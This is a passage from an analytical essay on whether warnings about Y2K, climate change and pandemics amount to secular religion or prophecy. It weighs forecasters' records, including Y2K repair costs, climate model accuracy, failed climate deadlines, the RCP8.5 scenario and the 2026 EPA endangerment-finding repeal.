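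Gary North expected modern industrial society to end, and looked forward to it. He was a Christian Reconstructionist. Reconstructionists believe that strict biblical law must govern society before Jesus returns. North predicted that Y2K would destroy every national government in the West, and added, "Call me an optimist." His view is closer to Norman Cohn's definition of millenarian belief than anything campaigners said about nuclear war or famine, because he thought the collapse would clear the way for a godly society on earth. Some secular writers had similar hopes. In a novel by the libertarian Don Tiggre, the survivors enjoy an economic boom without income tax.

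None of this applies to de Jager, who wanted to prevent the collapse. A critic who treats Y2K as a single movement criticizes engineers for North's theology, which they didn't share. Most programmers weren't alarmed. The writer in The New York Review of Books asked for six months and could not find one professional programmer or software executive with serious concerns about the consequences. Charles Simonyi of Microsoft rated his concern at zero on a ten-point scale.

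### Churches and the date

Philip and Harpold write in *‘Party Over, Oops, Out of Time’* that dozens of books from Christian publishers connected Y2K with the last days. Many evangelical and fundamentalist churches sold or gave away guides to preparing for Y2K, and some offered their members discounts on long-lasting food, water purifiers and diesel generators. The television preacher Jerry Falwell suggested that God might be using Y2K to humble America.

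Other evangelicals were calmer. Bill Merrell, an official of the Southern Baptist Convention, called for "preparation, not panic" in Baptist Press, citing a Senate report. Dave Hunt, who wrote popular books about biblical prophecy, published *Y2K: A Reasoned Response to Mass Hysteria* in 1999. So people could believe in the end times without expecting the computer problem to bring them about.

Philip and Harpold relied on books, broadcasts and websites, which don't show how many churchgoers shared the views in them. In a national survey in June 1999, 78 per cent of American adults expected no problems or only minor inconveniences. The remaining fifth or so, of any faith or none, may have expected something worse.

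Some of the religious language came from people who were checking the facts. In 1998 Senator Robert Bennett compared the threat to the Tower of Babel, because computers that couldn't exchange data might leave people unable to talk to one another. The Senate committee he chaired later held 35 hearings, and none of its findings depended on the biblical comparison.

### Millenarian panic or racket

Several writers compared the alarm to a religion once the date had passed. Scientific American's *Y2What?* said everyone has "a bit of the believer, who follows a prophet to a mountaintop". A year earlier the magazine had published de Jager's "So Many Bugs... So Little Time".

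Philip and Harpold made the fullest argument. They saw the panic as a new version of old stories about the end of the world, in which the collapse of a computer network replaced divine judgment. They thought people who dismissed the panic often relied on the same kind of story, and wrote that the absence of a collapse was "irrelevant to the main thrust of our argument". This is honest, but it means no one can use their theory to decide whether to repair a computer. If North's thinking and the debunkers' thinking had the same religious structure, that structure can't explain why the debunkers were right.

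The other popular charge was fraud. In 1997 David Loblaw set up a website called "Year 2000 Computer Bug Hoax", where he argued that nobody making money from the problem would admit the truth before 2000. Within a week of the new year, Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, reported claims that computer consultants had invented the problem, though he thought the benefits of the work had exceeded the costs. Consultants did profit, and Gartner, one of the firms that did most to spread concern, also sold advice on what to do about it. This conflict of interest was a good reason to check Gartner's figures, but the faults in the code were real.

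Quiggin had a better explanation, which doesn't need a conspiracy. A manager who proposed waiting to see what broke would get little credit if all went well, and might face blame or a lawsuit if anything failed. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because a quiet New Year would look like success. These incentives affected what people said as well as what they spent. Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British project privately expected small effects, but didn't tell worried senior managers because he needed their support to get changes made. A critic would be right to complain that he withheld information his bosses needed to decide how much to spend, but this epistemic failure has nothing to do with prophecy.

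### What the repairs cost

Nobody added up the bills. Many organisations simply counted their lines of code, and a common estimate was a dollar per line. The Senate Special Committee collected these figures:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | United States | about $100 billion |
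| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

Gartner had earlier forecast $600 billion, at first for the United States alone and then for the whole world. Morgan Stanley expected a worldwide cost about one-seventh as high, but the press almost entirely ignored this estimate. All these totals probably overstate the cost of the fault itself, because companies also bought new computers and software they would have needed soon anyway.

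### What failed

Some failures came years early. In the late 1980s a British shop, probably Marks & Spencer, received tinned meat with a use-by date of 01/00, and its computer rejected the tins as more than 80 years old. On 1 January 1999 the passport readers at Sweden's main airports failed, as did the card readers at Norwegian petrol stations, though staff fixed both within hours. In surveys before 2000, over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, though the public had noticed almost none of them.

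After 1 January 2000, the Senate Special Committee listed hundreds of failures, though it couldn't verify each one. In the United States, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, a ground station for spy satellites broke down, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down because they read the date as 1900. Dialysis machines failed in Egypt, as did prison doors in British Columbia. The committee thought its list was far from complete, because organisations had no reason to publicise their mistakes. Britain and Germany were among 32 countries that officially reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had found some. But the missing cases were probably small, because a long power cut is harder to hide than a wrong bank balance.

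One of the most serious known failures happened at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, which used a computer to estimate pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The risk depends on the mother's age, and from January 2000 the computer got the ages wrong. Staff didn't find the fault until May, and by then 154 women had received incorrect results.

### Those who prepared and those who didn't

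Quiggin's main evidence comes from countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a British business group, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Russia spent about $4 million on military preparations, compared with nearly $4 billion in the United States. Neither Italy nor Russia had a serious breakdown.

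Defenders of the repairs offer several explanations. The Conversation argues that software patches spread around the world and protected people who had done nothing themselves. The Senate Special Committee thought it had underestimated how much work other countries did in the last two months of 1999, when they could copy tested methods. Some countries just set their clocks back, and others had extra staff ready to run equipment by hand. The committee also noted that multinational companies had repaired their systems abroad.

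Quiggin replied that if Italy could rely on other people's work, Australia could have done the same and saved much of the A$12 billion it reportedly spent. That seems right for most organisations, but not everyone could have waited, because somebody had to write the patches. He also rejected the idea that poorer or less advanced countries were safer because they had fewer computers. This might be true of very poor countries, but Italy had plenty of computers, and old machines should have been more prone to the fault than new ones.

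The comparison with Italy is strong evidence that a modern economy didn't need exhaustive repairs to avoid collapse. It can't show what would have happened with no repairs, because Italy did fix critical systems. Some Italian systems still failed, including court computers in Naples and Venice, and the system at a court in Bari erased its data for 1999.

Surveys had also found many of America's 23 million small businesses unprepared, yet few reported any trouble. The government council in charge of Y2K suggested that firms had fixed their problems quickly without telling anyone. Quiggin observed that, if so, "fix on failure", or waiting until something broke, had worked. It probably had, because a shop with one accounting program can repair it or use paper for a day, but a bank with 50,000 connected programs may not find the fault that quickly. The Sheffield case shows another weakness in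 the strategy, since staff can't fix a failure until they notice it.

The best evidence that repairs made a difference comes from businesses that used the same software. CyberCash offered merchants a free upgrade to its credit card software, and some who didn't install it charged customers twice for the same purchase. A Portland trucking firm that had skipped an upgrade couldn't open its accounts. These comparisons are better than those between countries because only the repair differed. They also show that many of the consequences were modest.

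Defenders also cite the faults that engineers found in testing. When Chrysler set a factory's clocks forward to 2000, most of the machinery worked, but the security system failed and employees couldn't open the doors for several hours. A test like this proves that a fault existed and shows its effect at one site, but not whether failures would have spread or whether fixing them in advance was cheaper. Britain's tax authority, the Inland Revenue, spent £30 million and said that a failure could have cost ten times as much. On those figures, the work was worth paying for if the chance of failure without it was more than 1 in 10. A chance that high seems likely for an organisation whose calculations rely heavily on dates, but much less likely for the fax machines and microwave ovens that other offices were checking.

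Sceptics could also make their case before 2000. Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000. Organisations such as New York State's government started their 1999–2000 financial year without notable trouble. No critical system failed that year, so Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. This goes slightly too far, because some programs use only the current date and couldn't fail until 2000 began. But by September 1999 there was good reason to expect a quiet New Year, and Quiggin said so in the Australian Financial Review. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury noted that firms knew exactly when the problem would arrive and could plan around it. The Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence.

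The evidence supports repairing critical systems in large organisations, but not spending anywhere near as much as the United States, Britain and Australia did, though nobody has done the detailed study needed to show how much was wasted. The predictions of collapse have the least support, because nothing close to a collapse happened even where preparation was poor. Some of the disagreement arises because people have different claims in mind. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that his side had always made an exception for critical systems that needed exact timing.

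### What the forecasters said afterwards

In 2000 de Jager considered why Italy had escaped. He called its escape "a fact I cannot refute" and admitted that, with hindsight, his cautious strategy had been "faulty". He still thought that ignoring the problem would have been gross negligence given what people knew beforehand. He was much more candid than Paul Ehrlich was about the predicted famines that didn't happen, because de Jager named the evidence against his view and didn't move the date. Two decades later he was more defensive, complaining to Columbia Engineering that people had looked only at "the Rapture that didn't happen" and ignored the work.

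*Millennialists delayed but not defeated* (Cimino, 2000) reports that Yourdon took the quotations from *Time Bomb 2000* off his website. He said that for a few people the threat had brought "a profound and permanent change", even though the computers hadn't collapsed. That may be so, but the book had warned about depressions and power cuts. North deleted his forecasts of a return to nineteenth-century life and went on publishing reports of glitches. Others found new dates. A group called the Year 2000 Institute warned of a disaster on 8 September 2001, when Unix clocks would reach a billion seconds and need an extra digit, but that date also passed quietly.

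Yardeni's recession didn't happen, and the world economy grew by more than 4 per cent in 2000. He had put the chance of a recession at 60 per cent, so one year of growth can't prove his forecast wrong, but the supply failures that were supposed to cause the recession didn't happen either.

Karl Müller, a social scientist in Vienna, took the rarer step of assessing his own predictions in *Y2k*. He listed seven claims he had made before 1 January 2000 and counted five as confirmed. Those five mostly classify the problem, for example as the first global challenge of a new kind of society, so a quiet New Year could hardly have refuted them. He admitted that his two claims about the size of the damage were wrong. He also conceded the sceptics' central point, that countries had done well largely regardless of how much they had prepared.

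Y2K has become a standard example of a false alarm raised by experts, especially among people who doubt warnings about the climate. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K alarm before 2000. He hadn't noticed any of them supporting the few people who argued for fixing computers as they failed. The Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, did not begin its commentary on the Y2K scare until 15 January 2000.

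## Climate change described as a religion

Critics have made the secular-religion charge about climate change more often than about any other danger. The warning begins with simple physics. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, which slows the escape of heat into space and warms the planet. It is harder to say how much the planet will warm, how much damage that will do and how much people should pay to prevent it, and the critics don't all dispute the same points.

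### From Crichton to Shellenberger

The best-known version of the charge comes from Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*. In *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club*, a speech in San Francisco, Crichton (2003) called environmentalism "the religion of choice for urban atheists". He said it had an Eden, a fall into pollution and a coming day of judgement, with sustainability as salvation and organic food as communion. He thought nobody could remove religion from the human mind, so people who give up God find a substitute.

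Crichton also argued that environmentalists ignore evidence. He listed failed predictions, including Ehrlich's famines, and compared environmentalists to the man with a doomsday placard who just sets a new date. The comparison is fair to Ehrlich. But none of the failures on the list concerned the climate, and Crichton discussed the strength of the evidence for global warming in only one sentence of the speech, where he called it "far weaker than its proponents would ever admit".

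He then listed what he said were facts that newspapers refused to report, but several were false. He said the pesticide DDT hadn't killed birds, but one of its breakdown products thinned the eggshells of eagles, falcons and pelicans, whose numbers recovered after the United States banned DDT in 1972. He said second-hand smoke had never been a health hazard, but the US Surgeon General concluded in 2006 that it causes lung cancer and heart disease. He said Antarctica was gaining ice, but it lost roughly 2,700 billion tonnes between 1992 and 2017. He was right that birth rates were falling almost everywhere.

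Ten days after Crichton's speech, the economist Robert Nelson gave a more learned one at a law school in Ohio. In *Environmental Religion*, Nelson (2004) described environmentalism as "Calvinism minus God" and traced it to the Puritans of Massachusetts. In his account, environmentalists see the climate as God's domain and people who change it as playing God. He likened the punishments that environmentalists predict to the floods, famines and pestilence of the Old Testament.

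Sea level rises because water expands as it warms and melting glaciers add to it, and the resemblance to the flood in Genesis is not evidence against this. But Nelson also made an argument that does not depend on theology. The economist Robert Mendelsohn had estimated that moderate warming would benefit most of the northern temperate zone, and Nelson complained that environmentalists never tried to refute this because they saw warming as a sin rather than a cost. That may be true of some campaigners, but economists did take up the question. Mendelsohn's Yale colleague William Nordhaus had been recommending a carbon tax since the early 1990s, and Mendelsohn's own research also found that hot, poor countries would lose from warming.

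Nelson made two concessions that weaken the charge. He thought economists had a religion too, with growth as salvation and the Hoover Dam as a cathedral, a view he developed at length in *The New Holy Wars* (2010). If both sides are religions, the label is no reason to choose one over the other. He also said that wanting cleaner air or less cancer is not in itself a religious belief. People who worry about warming because of heatwaves and failed harvests have the same kind of motive.

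Two politicians gave the charge a larger audience. Václav Klaus, then the Czech president, compared environmentalism to both religion and communism in *Blue Planet in Green Shackles* (2007). Nigel Lawson, a former British chancellor, wrote of "the new religion of global warming" in *An Appeal to Reason* (2008). Both relied mainly on the economic argument that future generations will be much richer than we are, so it makes little sense for us to sacrifice a lot for them. Using figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, Lawson calculated that even in a bad case, people in poor countries would be 8.5 times as well off in a century as they are now, instead of 9.5 times.

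This is a serious argument that has nothing to do with religion, and its weaknesses are also economic. An average hides how much the worst-affected people lose, and the calculation assumes that growth will continue almost regardless of the damage. It also gives little weight to the small chance that things turn out much worse than expected.

The journalist Joel Garreau was more careful than the others. In *Environmentalism as Religion* (2010), he called the evidence for warming overwhelming and said that describing environmentalism as a religion does not mean warming isn't real. He compared the movement with scholars' lists of religious features and found many matches, such as carbon offsets, which let people pay to relieve their guilt as indulgences once did. He also thought critics on the political right used the label to dismiss environmentalism as irrational.

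In his bestseller *Apocalypse Never* (2020), the former climate activist Michael Shellenberger called environmentalism the dominant secular religion of the educated elite. He accepts that people are warming the planet but denies that this will end the world. One of his main arguments is that natural disasters kill far fewer people than they used to. The World Meteorological Organization counted more than 50,000 deaths a year from weather disasters in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s. The decline mostly reflects better forecasts, shelters and buildings, so it shows that people can adapt, not that storms have become milder.

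### Guilt, heresy and evidence

These writers' arguments make a stronger case together than any one of them does alone. The combined argument is that environmentalists feel guilty about ordinary life, punish those who disagree and hold on to their forecasts when later evidence contradicts them.

Guilt is easy to find in the climate movement, though it has no bearing on how carbon dioxide affects the climate. First Things (2010) quotes the philosopher Stephen Asma, who listed new sins such as leaving the lights on and new heresies such as "failure to compost". Guilt could plausibly do some harm, because people who want to feel better may prefer small sacrifices to whatever cuts emissions most. This might help explain why some greens who gave up flying also campaigned to close nuclear plants.

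The treatment of heretics matters more, because a field that punishes dissent will be slow to find its own mistakes. Garreau collected insults aimed at the physicist Freeman Dyson, a mild sceptic, including "a pompous twit" and "a cesspool of misinformation". The Boston Globe columnist Ellen Goodman wrote that people who denied global warming were on a par with Holocaust deniers. Scientists sometimes behaved badly as well. In emails that hackers took from the University of East Anglia in 2009, the climatologist Phil Jones promised to keep two papers that questioned the temperature record out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". An inquiry criticised the university's scientists for secrecy but didn't doubt their honesty, and the IPCC report cited both papers.

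Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley who distrusted the published temperature histories, set up a team to build a new one, partly with money from a foundation run by the industrialist Charles Koch. By 2012 the team had found almost the same warming as other researchers, and Muller announced that he had changed his mind. We can't know how campaigners would have reacted to the opposite result, but a sceptic was able to check the central measurement and confirmed it.

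### Dunlap's secular faith

The historian Thomas Dunlap made much the same comparison without meaning to discredit anyone. In *Environmentalism, a Secular Faith*, Dunlap (2006) borrowed William James's idea of religion as belief in an unseen order to which people should adjust their lives. By that standard, environmentalism is religious because it goes beyond laws and elections and tells people which car to drive, which nappies to buy and how to "get right with the universe".

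Dunlap thought that the movement's opponents had a faith of their own, in progress and the conquest of nature. When Rachel Carson warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), chemical industry spokespeople accused her of betraying humanity, which did not address her claim about residues. James's definition of religion is about as broad as Durkheim's, so it covers both the movement and its opponents.

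Dunlap identified a real confusion among environmentalists. Ecologists can find out which species are dying out, but their science can't establish why we should save them. Dunlap thought environmentalists kept looking to science for that justification because they wouldn't admit to having a faith. Climate change raises the same problem, since measuring how much the world has warmed doesn't settle what rich countries owe to poor ones or what the living owe to the unborn. Dunlap located the faith in such judgements of value, whereas Crichton located it in the claims of fact. Rubin warned critics that the religious label wouldn't help them, while Dunlap thought that accepting something like it might help environmentalists.

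A British judge had to decide a version of this question in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at the property company Grainger until it made him redundant in 2008. He said it did so because he believed that people have a duty to prevent catastrophic climate change. He had given up flying, ate less meat and composted his food waste. British regulations banned discrimination at work over "religion or belief", which included philosophical beliefs.

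Mr Justice Burton ruled that such a belief could qualify if it met five conditions:

- the person genuinely holds it
- it is a belief and not just an opinion based on the information available at present
- it concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life
- it is cogent, serious, cohesive and important
- it deserves respect in a democratic society and doesn't conflict with other people's fundamental rights

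Grainger's lawyers argued that Nicholson's view could not be a philosophical belief because it rested on science. Burton disagreed, and the two sides settled before a tribunal could decide why Nicholson had lost his job.

Burton was deciding what an employer may sack people for. His ruling doesn't imply that a protected belief is either true or irrational, though a critic might cite the second condition, which seems to favour claimants whose beliefs don't depend on the latest evidence. The regulations also covered a lack of belief, so a sceptic could have brought the same kind of claim.

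### The Environmental Protection Agency and the "climate change religion"

On 12 March 2025 Lee Zeldin, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, announced 31 actions to loosen regulation. He said in the press release that "we are driving a dagger straight into the heart of the climate change religion" (EPA, 2025). The actions also covered limits on mercury and fine soot particles, pollutants that harm people regardless of climate change.

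Zeldin repeated the phrase in a Wall Street Journal article, which the agency reprinted in *Administrator Zeldin in WSJ* (2025), and added that the same actions were "ushering in America's Golden Age". An imminent golden age for a whole nation is closer to Norman Cohn's definition of millenarian belief than a limit on exhaust fumes is. Zeldin's phrase was a political slogan and should not be read as theology, and the same applies to campaigners' talk of an apocalypse.

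Several religious leaders objected in Inside Climate News' *Faith Leaders Push Back After EPA Head Disparages Climate Action as 'Religion'*. Rabbi Jennie Rosenn complained that Zeldin had insulted religion, science and efforts on climate change. The Catholic theologian Daniel DiLeo thought Zeldin had an "impoverished understanding of religion" that confined it to private piety. Mitchell Hescox, an evangelical minister, accused the administration of practising "the religion of fossil fuels", and another minister called Trump's movement a cult. These counter-charges are no better as evidence than the original charge. The sociologist Lynn Hempel gave a more useful response. She agreed that climate activism has some parallels with religion, such as hope for a better world and predictions that resemble the end times. She also said that people who can't follow the science have to put some trust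 in scientists, which is also true of medicine and aircraft.

The most important of the 31 actions concerned the endangerment finding, the agency's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding gave the agency the legal basis to limit emissions from vehicles. Zeldin revoked it on 12 February 2026, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks.

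EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives two legal grounds. One is that the Clean Air Act doesn't allow the agency to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. The other is that the standards were futile because they couldn't materially affect the climate. The agency also said that the repeal would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. It didn't present evidence that concern about the climate was a faith held against the facts, though the rescission was the place to present any it had. Zeldin's anniversary article, which appears in EPA's *Administrator Zeldin in Washington Reporter* (2026), no longer mentions a climate religion and instead discusses vehicles that cost $2,400 less and the "annoying start/stop feature".

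The agency had originally planned to attack the science as well. Its August 2025 proposal argued that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding, according to Harvard EELP, a university programme that tracks environmental law. The proposal drew on a report by five sceptical scientists whom the energy secretary had chosen. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on open meetings and fair balance when it used the group. The agency left the report out of the final rule, citing "concerns raised by some commenters", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*. Andrew Dessler, who had organised 85 climate scientists to write a rebuttal, thought the agency "couldn't defend it in court". The rule, as quoted in E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, calls the repeal "a matter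 of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis".

The legal arguments are ordinary, and the courts may accept them. But the futility argument is hard to reconcile with the talk of religion. The agency used modelling to estimate how little the standards would cool the planet, and that calculation only makes sense if greenhouse gases warm it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the agency similarly argued that limits on new cars would achieve too little for the states to have a right to sue. The Supreme Court replied that agencies usually deal with huge problems one step at a time.

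Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026) reports that the court challenge to the repeal was still pending on 19 November. On 5 October, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the case, according to Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). It also refused to pause the proceedings and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The challengers include 24 states, a group of congregations in St. Louis and some young people who argue that the repeal burdens their religious freedom.

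In a separate Supreme Court case, the Justice Department is defending oil companies against a damages claim brought by Boulder, Colorado, by arguing that the Clean Air Act makes the Environmental Protection Agency the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, points out that this argument is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that the act gives the agency no such role.

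### Seventeen projections

Climate scientists have published numerical forecasts of warming since about 1970, so anyone can check whether they were right. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues (2020, Geophysical Research Letters) took 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 and compared each one with what happened between its publication and 2017.

Every such projection combines two guesses. One is about people, since the modeller has to assume how much carbon dioxide and other gases they will emit. The other is about physics, or how much the planet warms in response. A modeller can get the physics right and still miss the temperature because an economy collapsed or governments banned a gas. Hausfather and colleagues therefore scored each projection twice:

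1. They compared the projected warming per decade with the observed warming. Ten of the 17 projections agreed with the observations, within the margin of error.
2. They divided the projected warming by the projected change in "forcing", the extra heat that the gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. They did the same with the observed figures and compared the two ratios. This removes most of the error in the guess about emissions. Fourteen of the 17 agreed.

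The best-known case is the forecast that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988. His middle scenario projected warming about 50 per cent too fast, and sceptics have often cited it as a failure. But Hansen had assumed that methane and the gases that damage the ozone layer would keep rising quickly. Governments restricted the ozone-damaging gases from 1987, and methane's growth slowed for other reasons. The warming he projected per unit of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance, was consistent with observations.

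Hausfather and colleagues found that past climate models had no general tendency to exaggerate or understate warming. They tested only average surface temperature, and models have done worse on some other measures. Most overestimate warming high in the atmosphere above the tropics, and several of the newest are so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the IPCC gave them less weight in 2021. Climate scientists published most of the evidence for these faults.

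Some of the most accurate early forecasts of global warming came from an oil company, and it is hard to attribute them to its scientists' guilt about oil. Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues (2023) examined projections that Exxon's scientists had made or used between 1977 and 2003 and found that most were accurate. The projections averaged about 0.2 °C of warming per decade.

The World Meteorological Organization estimates that 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than the 1850 to 1900 average, and 2025 about 1.44 °C warmer. The years 2015 to 2025 were the eleven warmest on record. Individual years vary with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, but the underlying warming is now about 1.4 °C.

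### Deadlines that failed

Campaigners have a much worse record than the modellers. In 2007 the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski suggested that the Arctic Ocean could lose its summer ice by 2013. Two years later Al Gore, the former US vice-president, told a climate conference in Copenhagen that the Arctic had a 75 per cent chance of being ice-free for at least part of the summer within five to seven years. He credited the figure to Maslowski, who said he didn't know where it came from. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge physicist, then predicted that the summer ice would disappear by 2015 or 2016.

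Arctic summer sea ice has not disappeared. In the 1980s, about 7 million square kilometres survived each summer. That fell to a record low of 3.4 million in 2012 but was back at about 4.6 million in 2025, and there has been little further decline over the past twenty years. Scientists call the Arctic "ice-free" when less than 1 million square kilometres is left. Still, the ice has shrunk faster than most models projected in 2007, when the IPCC thought late-summer ice might last until near the end of the century. The IPCC now expects at least one ice-free September before 2050.

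The IPCC made its worst known mistake in 2007, when one volume of its report said the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035, perhaps sooner. The date came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine interview. In 2009 the Indian geologist V. K. Raina disputed claims of this kind, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed his paper as "voodoo science". This is the best single example for people who say that critics of climate science are treated as heretics, because the chairman insulted a critic who was right. But glaciologists found the error by tracing the date to its source, and the IPCC withdrew the date in January 2010, within months of the dispute. A later assessment estimated that the region would lose about a third of its ice by 2100 even if the world limits warming to 1.5 °C.

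The "twelve years" deadline came from a sound report by the IPCC, published in October 2018. It found that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. Newspapers counted the years from 2018 to 2030 and reported that the world had 12 years to prevent catastrophe. The following January the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the world ending in 12 years, though she later said nobody should have taken this literally. Myles Allen, one of the scientists behind the report, told protesters to be wary of the phrase. The risks increase with each tenth of a degree, both below and above 1.5 °C, and nothing special happens to the climate in 2030. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, so the world will almost certainly miss the 2030 target, and critics will probably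 add the date to their lists of failed predictions.

Claims about billions of deaths have the least support. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in 2019 that climate change would lead to the slaughter and starvation of 6 billion people this century. That would average about 74 million deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. The World Health Organization has estimated about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. That estimate covers only heat stress, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea, so it is probably too low, but not by a factor of 300. When a BBC interviewer asked Zion Lights, a spokeswoman for the group, to defend such claims, she conceded that scientists disputed them. She left the group in 2020 and began campaigning for nuclear power.

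The chemist James Lovelock wrote in 2006 that billions would die and that the few survivors would live in the Arctic. In an unusually plain retraction in 2012, he said that he had been alarmist and that the world hadn't warmed as quickly as he expected.

In 2007 a school governor went to court to keep Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* out of schools in England. The case came before Mr Justice Burton, who heard Nicholson's case two years later. Burton found Gore's main argument broadly accurate but listed nine errors. For example, Gore had implied that the sea could soon rise by 20 feet, which Burton said would take millennia.

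Critics can be careless with deadlines too. RealClearPolicy's *Environmentalism is a Fundamentalist Religion* (2022) accuses activists of predicting a planetary disaster by 2020 unless the United States and China cut their emissions by 80 per cent. The closest match is probably *Plan B*, a series of books in which the American environmentalist Lester Brown called for the world to cut emissions by 80 per cent by 2020. That target was wildly unrealistic, but missing it is different from a failed prediction of disaster.

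### RCP8.5

Critics had a much better point about a scenario called RCP8.5. Modellers need assumptions about future emissions, and for the IPCC's 2013 report they chose four "representative concentration pathways". The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5, the highest, leads to 4 to 5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

In the climate scenario RCP8.5, the world burns about five times as much coal in 2100 as it does now, and annual carbon dioxide emissions nearly triple. RCP8.5 began as a high-end case, but thousands of studies used it, and many described it as "business as usual", the future we should expect without new policies. Studies of crops, floods and heat deaths then reported results based on it as if they were forecasts, and journalists repeated them.

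Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, researchers in Canada, argued in 2017 that the coal burned in the RCP8.5 scenario might not even be recoverable. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made the same criticism for years and received a lot of abuse for it. In 2020 Hausfather, who had just found most of the old climate models accurate, wrote in Nature with Glen Peters that scientists should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. The Energy Department's sceptical report of 2025 also criticised the scenario, and on this point it was right. All these critics found the error in figures for coal and emissions, without needing the comparison with religion.

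Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues (2020) defended RCP8.5 because total emissions since 2005 had matched it to within about 1 per cent. But the four pathways had barely separated by 2020, so a good match so far is weak evidence about 2100. The same problem affects attempts to confirm *The Limits to Growth* from data that end before the predicted collapse. A better defence is that warming could still be severe with lower emissions if the climate turns out to be very sensitive or if thawing soils release a lot of carbon. These possibilities justify using an extreme scenario as a stress test, but not treating it as the expected future.

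The argument over the old top emissions scenario is now largely settled. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, judged emissions that high to be implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. This suggests that the warnings themselves helped, because governments subsidised solar panels partly out of concern for the climate. But the old scenario's assumptions about coal looked doubtful well before solar power became cheap. The new high scenario leads to roughly 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. The United Nations Environment Programme now expects about 2.8 °C under current policies, which is still a lot.

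### The sceptics' own forecasts

Few of the people who call climate concern a religion have published forecasts with a number and a date. Crichton did so as a joke in a note at the end of his 2004 novel *State of Fear*. He guessed that the world would warm by 0.812436 °C over the next century, and claimed that nobody else's guess was any better. In the roughly twenty years since, the world has warmed by about half a degree, well over half of what he guessed for the century.

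Lawson wrote in 2008 that there had been no further warming since the turn of the century. Short runs of years can hide a trend, and the average temperature for 2023 to 2025 was roughly 0.6 °C higher than in the years he described. In 2017 he told the BBC that the average temperature had slightly declined over the previous ten years. The think tank he founded later admitted that this was wrong.

Other sceptics predicted cooling. The American geologist Don Easterbrook expected decades of it from the early 2000s. In 2011 the Australian analyst John McLean said that year would probably be the coolest since 1956 or earlier. It was warmer than every year of the twentieth century except perhaps 1998. These predictions were as wrong as Wadhams's about the Arctic, and the evidence against them emerged just as quickly.

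John Christy, who co-wrote the Energy Department's report, has a better record of accepting corrections. In the 1990s he and Roy Spencer reported that satellites showed almost no warming of the lower atmosphere, which was probably the strongest evidence the sceptics had. Other scientists then found that the satellites were slowly losing height, and later that the time of day of their measurements was drifting. Christy and Spencer corrected their data both times. Their figures now show warming of about 0.15 °C per decade, somewhat less than at the surface.

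In 2005 the British climate scientist James Annan looked for sceptics who would bet on their views, as Simon had with Ehrlich. Two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, thought the sun was about to cool the earth and bet him $10,000 that 2012 to 2017 would be cooler than 1998 to 2003. The later period was clearly warmer. Unlike Ehrlich, who had posted Simon a cheque, the physicists didn't pay.

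## Pandemic preparedness described as prophecy

Carlo Caduff, an anthropologist at King's College London, compared American influenza experts to prophets without trying to discredit them, unlike most people who call concern about the climate a religion. Around 2005, American experts had warned the country that a devastating flu pandemic was coming. Caduff did fieldwork among scientists and public health officials in New York, and wrote about them in an article, *Pandemic prophecy, or how to have faith in reason* (2014), and a book, *The Pandemic Perhaps* (2015).

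### "Not if, but when"

Caduff was interested in how scientists speak with authority about something nobody can know yet. They could read a flu virus's genes, for example, but couldn't tell from them whether it would ever spread easily between people. Nguyen (2016), in *When the world catches cold*, explains that this uncertainty left room for forecasters to make bold, conflicting predictions and compete for the public's trust. Flu experts engaged in both provisional foresight, which people expect to revise, and prophecy, which treats the event as inevitable. Nguyen mentions this distinction, which comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

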